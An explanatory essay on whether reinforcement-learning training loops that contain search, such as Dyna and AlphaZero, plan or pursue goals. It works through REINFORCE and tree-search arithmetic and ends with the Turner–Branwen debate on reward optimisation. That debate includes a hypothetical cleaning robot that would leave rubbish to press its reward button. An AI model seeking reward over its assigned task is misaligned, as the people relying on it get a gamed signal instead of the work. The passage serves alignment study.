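# Training Loops That Contain Search: Is the Training Process Itself a Planner or an Agent?

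## Update rules, planners and the question of agency

In machine learning, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data. Most current systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that use many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input (a chess position, a screen of pixels, a question in English) into an output. To train a network, a computer runs it, compares the output with some standard, changes every weight a little in the direction that would have improved the result, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The usual method for choosing the change is gradient descent, which moves the weights a short way down the slope, or gradient, of an error measure. Moving them up the slope of a score is the same method with the sign reversed.

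On this description, nothing in training looks ahead, since each change depends on feedback that has already arrived. But some well-known training procedures contain a part that does. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, explores a tree of possible continuations before each move, and its network then learns to reproduce the result. Dreamer, a family of methods for games and robot control, trains its network inside a learned simulation of the task. More recently, developers have used rewards to train language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Whether the training process itself plans in such cases, or is even a kind of agent, something that pursues ends, depends on where in the process the looking ahead happens and what it is about.

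### The parts of a reinforcement learning system

In reinforcement learning, a program is trained with a reward, a number that scores what it did, rather than with worked examples of what it should have done. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, divides such a system into four parts. The policy maps each situation to probabilities over actions. A chess policy might give 0.6 to one move, 0.3 to another and spread the rest over the other moves. The reward signal defines success, for example +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 before the game ends. The value function estimates the long-run reward from a situation, so a position just after a sound queen sacrifice has a high value even though no reward has arrived yet. The fourth part, which many systems lack, is a model, meaning anything that predicts the next situation and reward from the current situation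 and an action. In chess, the rules provide a model of the player's own moves, but predicting the opponent's replies requires a further assumption.

Model-free methods don't use a model. Sutton and Barto describe them as trial-and-error learners, "almost the opposite of planning". Model-based methods use a model, whether a programmer wrote it or the system learned it.

The update rule is the procedure that changes the weights after each batch of data. The training loop is the whole cycle of generating data, computing the targets that the network should have produced, applying the update rule, and starting again. A training loop can contain components that its update rule lacks, such as a planner.

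Every reinforcement learning system is an agent with an explicit goal in the textbook sense, because the reward signal defines the goal. This convention for describing a learner and its surroundings applies to a lookup table for a toy maze as well as to AlphaZero, so it can't settle whether a trained network pursues anything, let alone whether the process that trained it does. There are more demanding definitions of agency. Abram Demski also drew a distinction between selection and control in 2019, which LessWrong's *Selection vs Control* page presents as a way of dividing up the notion of an "optimization process". These definitions and this distinction are of little use until it is clear what the loops compute.

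### One policy-gradient step

Take a position with two legal moves. The network outputs one number for each, a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits $h_1$ and $h_2$ into probabilities:

$$\pi_1=\frac{e^{h_1}}{e^{h_1}+e^{h_2}},\qquad \pi_2=\frac{e^{h_2}}{e^{h_1}+e^{h_2}}$$

The move probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. Suppose the gap is about 1.39, which gives move one a probability of 0.8 and move two 0.2. The program draws a move with these probabilities, gets move one, plays to the end and loses. The return, meaning the total reward from this point to the end of the game, is −1.

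A policy-gradient method first computes the direction in which the logits would have to move to make the sampled move more likely. That direction is the gradient of $\log \pi_1$. Its first component is $1-\pi_1 = 0.2$ and its second is $-\pi_2 = -0.2$. The method then multiplies this by the return and by a step size $\alpha$:

$$(h_1,h_2)\;\leftarrow\;(h_1,h_2)+\alpha\cdot(-1)\cdot(0.2,\,-0.2)\;=\;(h_1,h_2)+\alpha\,(-0.2,\,+0.2)$$

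With $\alpha = 1$ (real step sizes are far smaller), the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.99, and the probability of move one falls from 0.80 to about 0.73. In an actual network the logits depend on the weights, so the calculation continues back through the layers by the chain rule and produces a small change to each weight. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes its updates after the game is over, or "in retrospect", as Sutton and Barto put it.

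The step used two probabilities, the identity of the sampled move, the result of the game and a step size, all of which were known before the calculation began. It did not estimate how the opponent would have answered move two or how the program would play with its new weights. It made move two more likely without any evidence about that move.

Suppose both moves lose every time. A loss after move one still shifts the logits by (−0.2, +0.2), which favours move two. One time in five the program samples move two instead and loses, and the rule then shifts the logits by (+0.8, −0.8), four times as far in the opposite direction. Weighted by how often each occurs, the two shifts cancel: 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Averaged over many games, the rule correctly changes nothing, but each single update still shifts the logits when it shouldn't. In a longer game the rule is cruder still, because without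 further refinements every move gets the same −1, the good ones along with the blunder that lost.

Practical versions reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline from the return, often the value function's estimate for the position. If that estimate is −1 in the hopeless position, a return of −1 equals the baseline and the step is zero. Model-free learning can therefore include predictions. But this prediction is about the game under the current policy, and the update rule uses it to judge a return already received.

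The gradient makes it slightly too strong to say that the update rule has no foresight. Sutton and Barto show that the expected REINFORCE update points along the gradient of expected reward, which describes how a small change to the weights would affect that reward. A small enough step therefore improves expected performance. But the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current weights. The rule does not calculate how the policy will perform after a step of the size it actually takes, compare that step with a different one, or account for where the next thousand updates will lead from there.

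### What a planner adds

A planner predicts the results of its options before choosing one. Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes it in nearly the same way, as using a learned or given model to construct imagined trajectories or plans. In the two-move position, a planner would try each move in its model and run through the likely replies before recommending a move.

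Search often accompanies planning but is slightly different. A search generates several candidate actions or plans, scores them and keeps the better ones. A chess engine does this with a model of chess, so its search is also planning. Drawing sixty-four answers to an arithmetic problem from a language model and keeping those that pass a check is also search, but it isn't planning, because the procedure doesn't predict the result of an action before taking it.

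The timing of planning matters a good deal. Decision-time planning starts when the program meets a situation and ends when it chooses one action. Strong chess programs work like this, and may look dozens of moves ahead in the seconds or minutes they have. Background planning uses the model to improve the policy in advance, across many situations, so that the program can act without further planning when one of them comes up.

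The textbook's example of background planning is Dyna, an architecture that Sutton and Barto demonstrate in a small maze. The maze has 47 squares, and the only reward is +1 for reaching the goal. After each real step, Dyna records which square and which reward followed. This record is its model. It then picks *n* remembered pairs of square and action, reads off the predicted outcomes, and applies to them the same update rule that it applies to real experience. With *n* = 0, that is, with no planning, the program needed about 25 runs through the maze to reach near-optimal performance. With *n* = 5 it needed about five, and with *n* = 50 about three. The reason is easy to see halfway through the second run. The version without planning has learned only the last step before the goal, because each run extends its knowledge by one square. The version with fifty planning steps has already worked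 back from the goal through much of the maze. (The contrast flatters planning somewhat, since the method without it was one that passes information back a single step at a time; Sutton and Barto point out that a multi-step method would have done better.)

Dyna applies the same update rule to real and simulated experience. Planning supplies the simulated experience, which helps only as long as the model is right. In another maze, Sutton and Barto opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old route in place. Dyna never switched because its model did not contain the new path, and the more it planned, the less likely it became to leave the old route and discover the shortcut.

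Decision-time planning can also supply training data. Sutton and Barto note that conventional game programs use search to improve their estimates for the current position, pick a move, and then discard the improved estimates. If a program instead stores these estimates and trains its network to reproduce them, each search yields a training example, called a search target. Hamrick and colleagues describe loops in which the planner's results also train the policy, and the improved policy then guides the planner in the next round. AlphaZero is one such loop. Its planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates its simulations on the continuations that have scored best so far.

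### Selection and prediction

People who say that gradient descent lacks foresight often have natural selection in mind. A mutation arises whether or not it will be useful, and it tends to spread if its carriers leave more offspring under present conditions. Selection cannot favor a mutation that is harmful now because it would be beneficial fifty generations later. Gradient descent similarly follows the slope at the current weights, even when that slope leads to a dead end.

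Douglas (2026), a researcher on agency and optimisation, builds a general distinction on this likeness in *Optimisation*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Something may be very good at achieving an outcome because predictions about how to achieve it guide its behaviour, or because some process selected the behaviour for achieving it. Bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics are a product of selection, while a hacker who works out how to break into a secure system relies on prediction. Douglas groups gradient descent on Atari games with the bacteria and a tree search that plays Connect Four with the hacker. AlphaZero goes in a third column, "Weird Mix", along with the selective breeding of dogs, in which a breeder foresees the animal he wants and selection produces it.

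A predictive optimiser can find a new way to reach its goal when circumstances change, within the limits of its model of the world, whereas a selected behaviour often fails outside the conditions that selected it. A selected thing can also reliably bring about an outcome without intending it. Someone who mistakes a selective training process for a predictive one will therefore expect intentions and flexible pursuit of a goal where there may be neither.

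Douglas complicates the definition in a footnote by counting behaviour as guided by prediction even when whoever made the thing did the predicting. Engineers predict a great deal when they build training loops, so on a generous reading, gradient descent on Atari would also be predictive. His own table rules that reading out, but the footnote shows how much the label depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

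A commenter under the post objected that gradient descent is not a selective process either, because selection needs a population whose members differ and only some of which survive. Gradient descent has "no pool of candidates", no acceptance or rejection and no real competition. The commenter added that the difference might matter in practice, because evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights and favour those that score well, appear to behave differently from gradient descent when they train a language model. Another reader replied that both processes work locally, with little or no foresight, in a space of very many dimensions. On this view, one can regard gradient descent as a competition among all the possible small steps, in which the local slope determines the winner.

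The reply has some mathematical support. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Oly Sourbut with conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. In the simplest version, a parent has two offspring with tiny random mutations, equally likely in every direction, and the fitter of the two is more likely to survive. The average step from one generation to the next then follows the slope of fitness. The equivalence holds only on average, because each mutation goes in a random direction, while gradient descent calculates a direction from data. The objector is therefore right about the mechanism, since ordinary gradient descent never tries out two versions of a network and discards one. The dispute hardly matters to the question of foresight, because neither side finds much foresight in either process.

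Other comments in the same thread are more relevant to AlphaZero because they point out that selection and prediction nest inside each other. One gives the example of an art lover who predicts that a contest will turn up good art. The contest selects among the entries, and the artists who enter it predict what will win. Another comment suggests that a predictive optimiser may well contain selective parts, but is distinguished by having a part that consists of beliefs about external reality. By that test, AlphaZero's tree search is predictive, even though it compares candidates and favours the better ones, while its update rule is not. "Weird mix" is a fair name for a loop that contains both, but it leaves open whether the search's foresight belongs to the loop as a whole.

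### Lookahead in the task and lookahead over updates

The answer depends on what is being predicted. Lookahead in the task predicts what follows from actions inside the game, simulator or problem that the network is learning. Lookahead over updates predicts how a change to the weights will affect later behaviour, either the learner's own or another learner's.

In the two-move position, lookahead in the task would mean simulating move one, finding that it leads to a lost game, and recommending move two. The network would then train on that recommendation, which would be a much better target than a −1 from one lost game. But the step towards that target would still be an ordinary gradient step, computed from the slope at the current weights.

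Lookahead over updates would begin with the proposed change, the shift of (−0.2, +0.2). The training process would calculate that the shift lowers the probability of move one to 0.73 and estimate how well the resulting policy would perform. It might also estimate which games the new policy would generate and which further updates those games would cause. It would then make either that change or a different one. Such a process could accept a worse policy today because it predicted a better one after another month of training. A chess search cannot do this at any depth, because its model includes the pieces and squares but not the network's weights.

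For any training loop that contains search, it therefore helps to ask what the lookahead predicts, who set the standard it is used to meet, and what the loop would lose without the lookahead.

Asking what the lookahead predicts distinguishes a search over moves on a board from a search over changes to the weights. A planner also needs a standard for scoring the futures it predicts. If engineers wrote the rule for winning, the search finds means to an end that they chose, and a loop that set or revised its own standard would have a better claim to agency. The last question, how much the planner contributes, has to be answered by experiment, because a planner can look impressive and contribute little. The test is to remove or restrict the search and see how performance changes. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model. They restricted the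 search separately when computing training targets, when choosing moves during training, and when playing afterwards.

When Dyna learns a maze, its lookahead predicts the next square and the reward for entering it. Sutton and Barto set the standard for success by placing a reward of +1 at the goal. Without the lookahead, the program still learns the route but needs about eight times as many runs.

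## AlphaZero: tree search that writes the training targets

AlphaZero uses planning to produce the targets that its network learns to match, whereas Dyna uses planning to produce extra experience, which the update rule treats like any other. AlphaZero starts with random weights and no knowledge of chess, shogi or Go beyond the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes training a separate copy for each game, entirely on games that the copy played against itself.

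Each copy has one neural network with two outputs. For a position $s$ it returns a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$, which is the policy, and a number $v$, which estimates the result of the game for the player to move. With $\theta$ standing for the weights,

$$(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$$

Before every move of a self-play game, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search from the current position, which produces a list of move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. It plays one of the moves with high probability and stores the position together with $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program attaches $z$ to every stored position from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to bring $\mathbf{p}$ closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ closer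 to $z$, and the new weights guide the searches in the next games.

### A single search

The search grows a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for every legal move. The program keeps three numbers for each branch. The prior $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, the visit count $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated after it.

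The tree grows by one position per simulation, and a simulation has four phases. In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree. The score of move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Expansion adds the new position to the tree. Evaluation runs the network once on that position to get a value $v$ and the priors for the branches leading from it. If the game is over in that position, the program uses the actual result instead of $v$. In the last phase, backup, the program carries the value back along the path to the root. Along the way, it adds one to each visit count and updates each average, reversing the value's sign whenever the turn changes from one player to the other.

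The first term of the score favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each visit to a move shrinks its second term, while visits to the other moves slowly raise it, so the search never permanently abandons a move.

In the position from the previous section, the network gives 0.8 to move one, which loses, and 0.2 to move two. Suppose that move two wins, that the positions beyond move one average −0.9 and that those beyond move two average +0.9. (They fall short of −1 and +1 because some of the network's evaluations are off.) Take $c=5$, the value that Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, used in their version of AlphaZero for the board game Hex. At first the strong prior holds the search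 back, and after nine simulations it has divided its visits about evenly. After a hundred it has spent 20 on move one and 80 on move two. The scores then stand at

$$-0.9+5(0.8)\tfrac{10}{21}\approx 1.00,\qquad 0.9+5(0.2)\tfrac{10}{81}\approx 1.02$$

The moves' scores stay nearly equal because each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, which lowers that score.

The search takes the legal moves and their effects from the rules of the game. It picks moves for both sides with the same formula and the same network, which assumes that the opponent plays much like the program itself.

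### From visit counts to an update

To turn the visit counts into a target, the program divides each count by the total. A temperature $\tau$ can sharpen the result:

$$\pi_a=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=1$ the target in the example is (0.2, 0.8). As $\tau$ approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, used $\tau=1$ for the first thirty moves of each self-play game to add variety, then played the most visited move.

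The training loss, apart from a small penalty on large weights, is

$$l=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

The first term pulls the value towards the result. If the network had estimated −0.5 for the two-move position and the program went on to play move two and win, the squared error would be $(1+0.5)^2=2.25$, and gradient descent would raise the estimate. The second term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. For a softmax output its gradient in the logits is simply the difference between the two lists:

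$$\mathbf{p}-\boldsymbol{\pi}=(0.8-0.2,\;0.2-0.8)=(0.6,\,-0.6)$$

Subtracting this gradient from the logits, with a step size of 1 as before, shrinks the gap between them from 1.39 to 0.19 and lowers the probability of move one from 0.80 to about 0.55. Further steps move the probability towards 0.2, where the gradient is zero.

The policy-gradient step in the previous section only brought that probability down to 0.73, but the comparison of sizes means little, since engineers choose the step size. The difference that matters is in the evidence behind each step. REINFORCE had a single result, for move one, while the search evaluated positions beyond both moves. Nor did the program have to lose a game to find out that move one was bad, because with these visit counts it would usually have played move two. (It does have to finish the game before it trains on the position, since the value target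 needs a result. The policy target is complete as soon as the search stops.)

The contrast with REINFORCE is sharper when both moves lose, a case in which its shifts cancelled only on average. In the search, equal losses give both moves the same $Q$, so the scores balance only when the visits are in proportion to the priors. The target is then (0.8, 0.2), the same as the network's priors, and the gradient is zero. This isn't quite exact in real self-play, because the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that any move might be tried, and a little of that noise ends up in the target. In AlphaGo Zero, the noise has a weight of one quarter.

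Once the target exists, training is ordinary supervised learning. The update rule would work the same way if a grandmaster had written down the 0.2 and the 0.8.

### Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero

Two groups developed this loop independently in 2017. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named it Expert Iteration. In imitation learning, an apprentice network copies an expert's decisions, which is of limited use when no good expert exists. Their expert was a tree search guided by the apprentice. As the apprentice improved, so did the search, which gave the apprentice better decisions to copy. They compared the apprentice to a player's intuition and the search to deliberate analysis, which improves intuition and is in turn guided by it.

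They tested the method in Hex on a 9×9 board, where two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect a pair of opposite edges. To find out what the network should copy, they trained one network on the move that the search finally chose and another on the whole distribution of visits across moves. The two were about equally good at predicting the search's choice, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.) When two moves are almost equally good, their visit counts are close, so a network trained on the distribution gets only a small penalty for confusing them. Training can then make it more accurate in positions where a mistake matters more.

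After training on more data, the network alone roughly matched the 10,000-simulation search it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games. Anthony, Tian and Barber then used the network's move probabilities to guide the same search, and the guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one. Doubling the number of simulations in the unguided search raised its win rate to only 56%.

Anthony, Tian and Barber also compared Expert Iteration with REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Over five runs, Expert Iteration learned stronger policies faster and varied little from run to run. They attribute this stability to the search, which examines several replies to each move it recommends, so the network does not learn tricks that only work against its current opponent. Later in training, the network alone comfortably beat the full search from earlier stages. With 10,000 search iterations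 per move for each side, the finished program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

In October 2017, DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero as the latest version of AlphaGo. The original AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, used tree search only in play, after training was over. Its policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved by policy gradients, and its value network learned from games between copies of that policy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the change in AlphaGo Zero as placing "lookahead search inside the training loop".

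The difference between the versions is a little less sharp than this suggests. The value network in the AlphaGo that defeated Lee Sedol in March 2016 had already learned from fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself. Outside the AlphaGo family, researchers had earlier trained networks to copy a tree search on Atari games, but that search never used the networks, so training them did not improve it. The first version of the Expert Iteration paper appeared before the AlphaGo Zero paper was published but after DeepMind had submitted it.

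After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi. In matches of 100 games, it scored 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses against the chess program Stockfish, and 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against the shogi program Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the self-play games and 64, of a newer type, to train the networks, which gives an idea of how much of the training loop is search.

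### What the visit counts optimise

DeepMind's researchers had designed the selection formula by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what it computes. Let $\mathbf{q}$ be the list of the search's average values for the moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}_\theta$ the network's priors, and $\mathbf{y}$ any candidate list of move probabilities. The visit distribution approximates the $\mathbf{y}$ that maximises

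$$\sum_a q_a y_a-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}[\boldsymbol{\pi}_\theta,\mathbf{y}],\qquad \mathrm{KL}[\boldsymbol{\pi}_\theta,\mathbf{y}]=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{y_a}$$

The first sum is the expected value of choosing moves with probabilities $\mathbf{y}$. The second term penalizes departures from the network's prior and is zero when $\mathbf{y}$ equals the prior.

The derivation is short. An increase in $y_a$ changes the objective at the rate $q_a+\lambda_N\,\pi_\theta(a)/y_a$. At the maximum this rate must be the same for every move, because otherwise one could gain by shifting probability from a move with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. Now put the search's share of visits in place of $y_a$. The rate then becomes the selection score, with

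$$\lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt{N}}{k+N}$$

for $N$ simulations and $k$ legal moves. (Grill and colleagues count one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero.) Each simulation thus goes to the move for which one more visit would raise the objective most, and the visit shares climb towards the maximum. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, describe the exact solution as the policy that forces all the scores to be equal. The scores of 1.00 and 1.02 in the two-move position were already close to that. Solving the equation there gives probabilities of 0.204 and 0.796, and the visit counts gave 0.2 and 0.8.

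The weight on the penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. With the same values and 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training, the solution moves to about 0.08 and 0.92. Longer searches therefore depend less on the network's initial move probabilities and more on the values found during the search.

Several widely used model-free methods also maximise estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. Grill and colleagues point out that taking a single gradient step on such an objective, instead of solving it fully, gives a regularised policy gradient. AlphaZero's target is therefore closely related to ordinary policy improvement. AlphaZero differs in solving the objective fully for one position at a time, and in taking its values from lookahead.

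The lookahead makes the larger difference, as a one-player game in Frankston and Howard's paper shows. The player can go left for a guaranteed reward of 1, or go right and then choose between −3 and +2. An untrained policy picks each option half the time. Under that policy, going right is worth −0.5 on average, so the expected policy-gradient step makes going right less likely. The step makes it more likely only once the policy takes the +2 more than 80% of the time. Frankston and Howard's search, a variant that solves the equation above at every position in its tree, works back from the end. In a single search, it gives the +2 a probability of about 99.6% at the second choice, values going right at 1.98 as a result, and so recommends going right with a probability of 98.4%.

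Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) take this further in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*. They treat policy gradients and tree search as two examples of a policy improvement operator, which takes a policy and returns a better one, and they ask what the best such operator would be. They prove that if the operator may change the policy only in a certain set of situations, finding the best change amounts to solving a smaller decision problem built from those situations. On this account, policy improvement carried to its limit is planning. But their definition concerns the best policy attainable in a single update, so a worse policy now that would lead to a better one several updates later does not count as an improvement.

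All this depends on enough simulations and good enough values. With five simulations and up to 18 actions, most actions get no visits, and each of the others gets a share that is a multiple of one fifth. Grill and colleagues tested this with a scaled-down version of MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. At five simulations per step, replacing the visit counts with the exact solution improved performance substantially, mostly through better training targets. At fifty, changing the targets alone made no noticeable difference. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, which also builds its targets from estimated values and guarantees an improvement even with few simulations.

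More simulations don't correct wrong values. If the network overrates the positions that follow move one, the search will concentrate its visits there, and the network will be trained on a target that contains the mistake. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) identifies a reason why values can lag behind the policy: every position in a game has its own policy target, but all of them share one result.

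### Positions and weights

AlphaZero's search predicts what will happen on the board, but not how training on its recommendation will change the network. If losing a certain kind of endgame a few hundred times would teach the network more than winning the current game, no simulation could show this, because each simulation ends in a position whose value concerns only who will win. The noise at the root does help the program learn by leading it to try moves it would otherwise neglect, but engineers added the noise because they expected this benefit, which the search doesn't calculate.

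The update has the same limits as any other gradient step. The penalty for leaving the prior keeps the target for one position near the network's current move probabilities for that position. But all positions share the same weights, so a correction in one may worsen the network's play in another, and the penalty doesn't account for this. Nothing in the loop calculates such side effects in advance. If they turn up in later games, later searches may produce targets that correct them.

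AlphaGo Zero did have one component that compared different weights. After every 1,000 training steps, it played 400 games between the new network and the best one so far, both using search. The new network began generating the self-play games only if it won by a margin of more than 55%. This was a small search over weights, with candidates, a score and a rule for keeping the better one. The commenter on Douglas's post had objected that plain gradient descent lacks this kind of acceptance and rejection. However, the test evaluated a change that the optimiser had already made. It did not predict the effects of possible changes and choose among them, or estimate what a network would become after further training. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights, and Anthony, Tian and Barber had not found such a test necessary in Hex.

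The program that Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues built for Hex comes closer to mixing the two kinds of change. It searches by improving a copy of the network with REINFORCE on simulated continuations of the current game, and does not rely on a tree. This planner changes weights, but only to find good moves in that game. It resets the copy before the next game, and it still predicts who will win from a given position. The main network trains on the resulting recommendations with the same kind of gradient step as AlphaZero's.

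People set the standard for the search by writing the rules that decide who has won, and the engineers filled in the cases that those rules left open. In AlphaZero's training, a chess game that exceeded a maximum length counted as a draw. AlphaGo Zero trained under one set of Go scoring rules, which can score even unfinished positions, and played its matches under another. Most simulations stop before the end of the game, so the search relies on $v$, which the program learned for itself. But $v$ estimates the result under those rules, and training on each finished game moves it towards $z$.

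The engineers also chose the loss, which is separate from the game score. AlphaZero's update rule reduces the network's error in predicting the search's output and the game's result, and this usually makes the program win more. *AlphaZeroES* (2024) kept the same search and network but trained the weights to maximise the score directly, which gave better results on single-player problems. Engineers can therefore change the training objective without changing the planner.

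### Strength with and without search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much weaker AlphaGo Zero was without search. After forty days of training, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185. The raw network, which simply played its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. Even so, the raw network was almost as strong as the original AlphaGo, which was rated 3,144, used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

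Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes from results like these that lookahead during play is the main source of strength, because it corrects the network's errors, and that training beforehand is secondary. That fits the gap in ratings, but not the Hex experiment, in which the same search won 97% of its games when a trained network guided it. The raw network's rating also doesn't show how much training depends on search, because that network was trained entirely on targets produced by search.

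Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues took networks from three stages of one training run on the game Hex and measured how much stronger each became with a tree search of 800 iterations. The gain was 481 Elo points near the start, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. The figures come from separate tournaments, each with its own scale, so they are only roughly comparable, but the decline is what one would expect if the network was gradually learning what search could find.

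They also trained networks from scratch with searches of different quality. The simplest search sampled continuations from a fixed policy. Their own method adapts the policy as it searches, and was on average about 65 Elo points stronger when both used the same network. This advantage grew over about two million games of training. The program trained with the adaptive search beat MoHex 2.0, then the strongest open-source Hex program, by 375 games to 273, while the one trained with the simplest search lost to it by 540 to 108. Full tree search played about 20 Elo points stronger than the adaptive search and produced the strongest networks.

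## Whether AlphaZero pursues its reward

The rules of the game determine AlphaZero's reward. Gwern Branwen, a writer on machine learning, thinks the program is plainly trying to get that reward. Alex Turner, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), thinks this is a mistake. They have argued about it in several threads on LessWrong, although they hardly disagree about how the algorithm works.

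### Reward as a training signal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the common assumption that a capable enough program trained with rewards will make reward its goal. On Turner's account, reward acts on a network only through the update rule, which makes some behaviour more likely and some less. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever led to the reward, such as recognising rubbish, picking it up and steering towards the bin. This process does not automatically give the robot the further aim of increasing the number that its trainers record. The REINFORCE step described earlier fits this account, because the return of −1 multiplied the change to the logits but was never an input to the network.

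Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. One example is a cleaning robot that would leave rubbish on the floor to press the button that issues its reward. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

Selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the reward comes only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about genetic fitness. Neither argument establishes what a network will learn to pursue instead.

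The original essay left its scope unclear, and in September 2023 Turner added a note to clarify that it addressed model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE. He had accepted from the start that AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by predicting their rewards with unlimited computation, would maximise reward. AlphaZero falls between these methods and AIXI because it uses both a trained network and an explicit search over futures.

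### Branwen's case: the network as a cache

Branwen argues that planning programs do optimise reward and that an account that leaves them out misses the most important part of reinforcement learning. As a tree search expands, more of its simulations reach the end of the game, where the actual result replaces the network's estimate. A fully expanded tree would contain every possible game with its true result, so the network's mistakes would no longer affect the choice of move. Until then, the network serves as a cache, storing answers so that the search doesn't have to work them out again, and adding a cache to a program makes it faster without changing what it computes.

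He also cites the behavior of Go programs, which gave up stones or territory to make a win safer when they were ahead and took large risks when they were behind. They played this way because the search passed back only wins and losses, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by thirty. A program that had learned to value territory would not have played like that.

This is good evidence that the programs were not pursuing territory, but weaker evidence about search. A value network trained only on results would learn to value the two wins equally, so a player that relied on it without any search would give up territory too. Turner also counts winning as something that only accompanied the reward signal in training. But AlphaZero's copy of the rules computes the reward from who has won. Within a game of Go, a player that sought wins would therefore choose the same moves as one that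 sought the +1, and Turner's test could not distinguish them.

### Turner's reply: a learned evaluator

Branwen asked in what sense a tree search does not optimise the reward, and Turner at first agreed that it does. He later explained that he had meant a search that scores its final positions with the reward itself. If most of a system's optimisation came from such a search, he would accept that reward was its target. AlphaZero's search mostly scores positions with a learned evaluator, so he thought the combined system need not optimise the reward signal and might instead optimise something that correlated with it in training. He added that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search.

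One contributor to the LessWrong question page *When is reward ever the optimization target* suggested as a compromise that AlphaZero optimises a mixture of predicted reward and the actual reward from simulated games played to the end. Unlike the original AlphaGo, AlphaZero doesn't play out such games, so actual results rarely enter its search until late in a game of Go.

It is hard to say how much of the optimisation comes from search, because nobody in the exchange proposed a way to measure it. AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search make search look dominant, but the Hex matches make the network look just as important. The search and the network multiply each other's effect, so there is no obvious way to separate their contributions.

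Branwen and Turner disagree largely because Branwen reasons about what happens as search grows without limit, while Turner is talking about the system that people actually run. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, so no real search comes close to covering the complete tree. At realistic budgets, a search averages the network's estimates over many positions, and how much that helps depends on the kind of error. If the network misjudges each of 100 positions by 0.3, at random too high or too low, the errors largely cancel and the average is typically off by about 0.03. If the network overrates all 100 by 0.3 for the same reason, the average is also 0.3 too high, and averaging over a million such positions doesn't reduce the error. To correct it, the search must get past those positions to ones that the network judges properly, or to the end of the game.

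Turner and Branwen also mean different things by "the system". Turner means the trained player, and asks what it pursues. Branwen often means the whole training loop, which keeps moving the network's estimates towards the true results of finished games and so eventually corrects any error.

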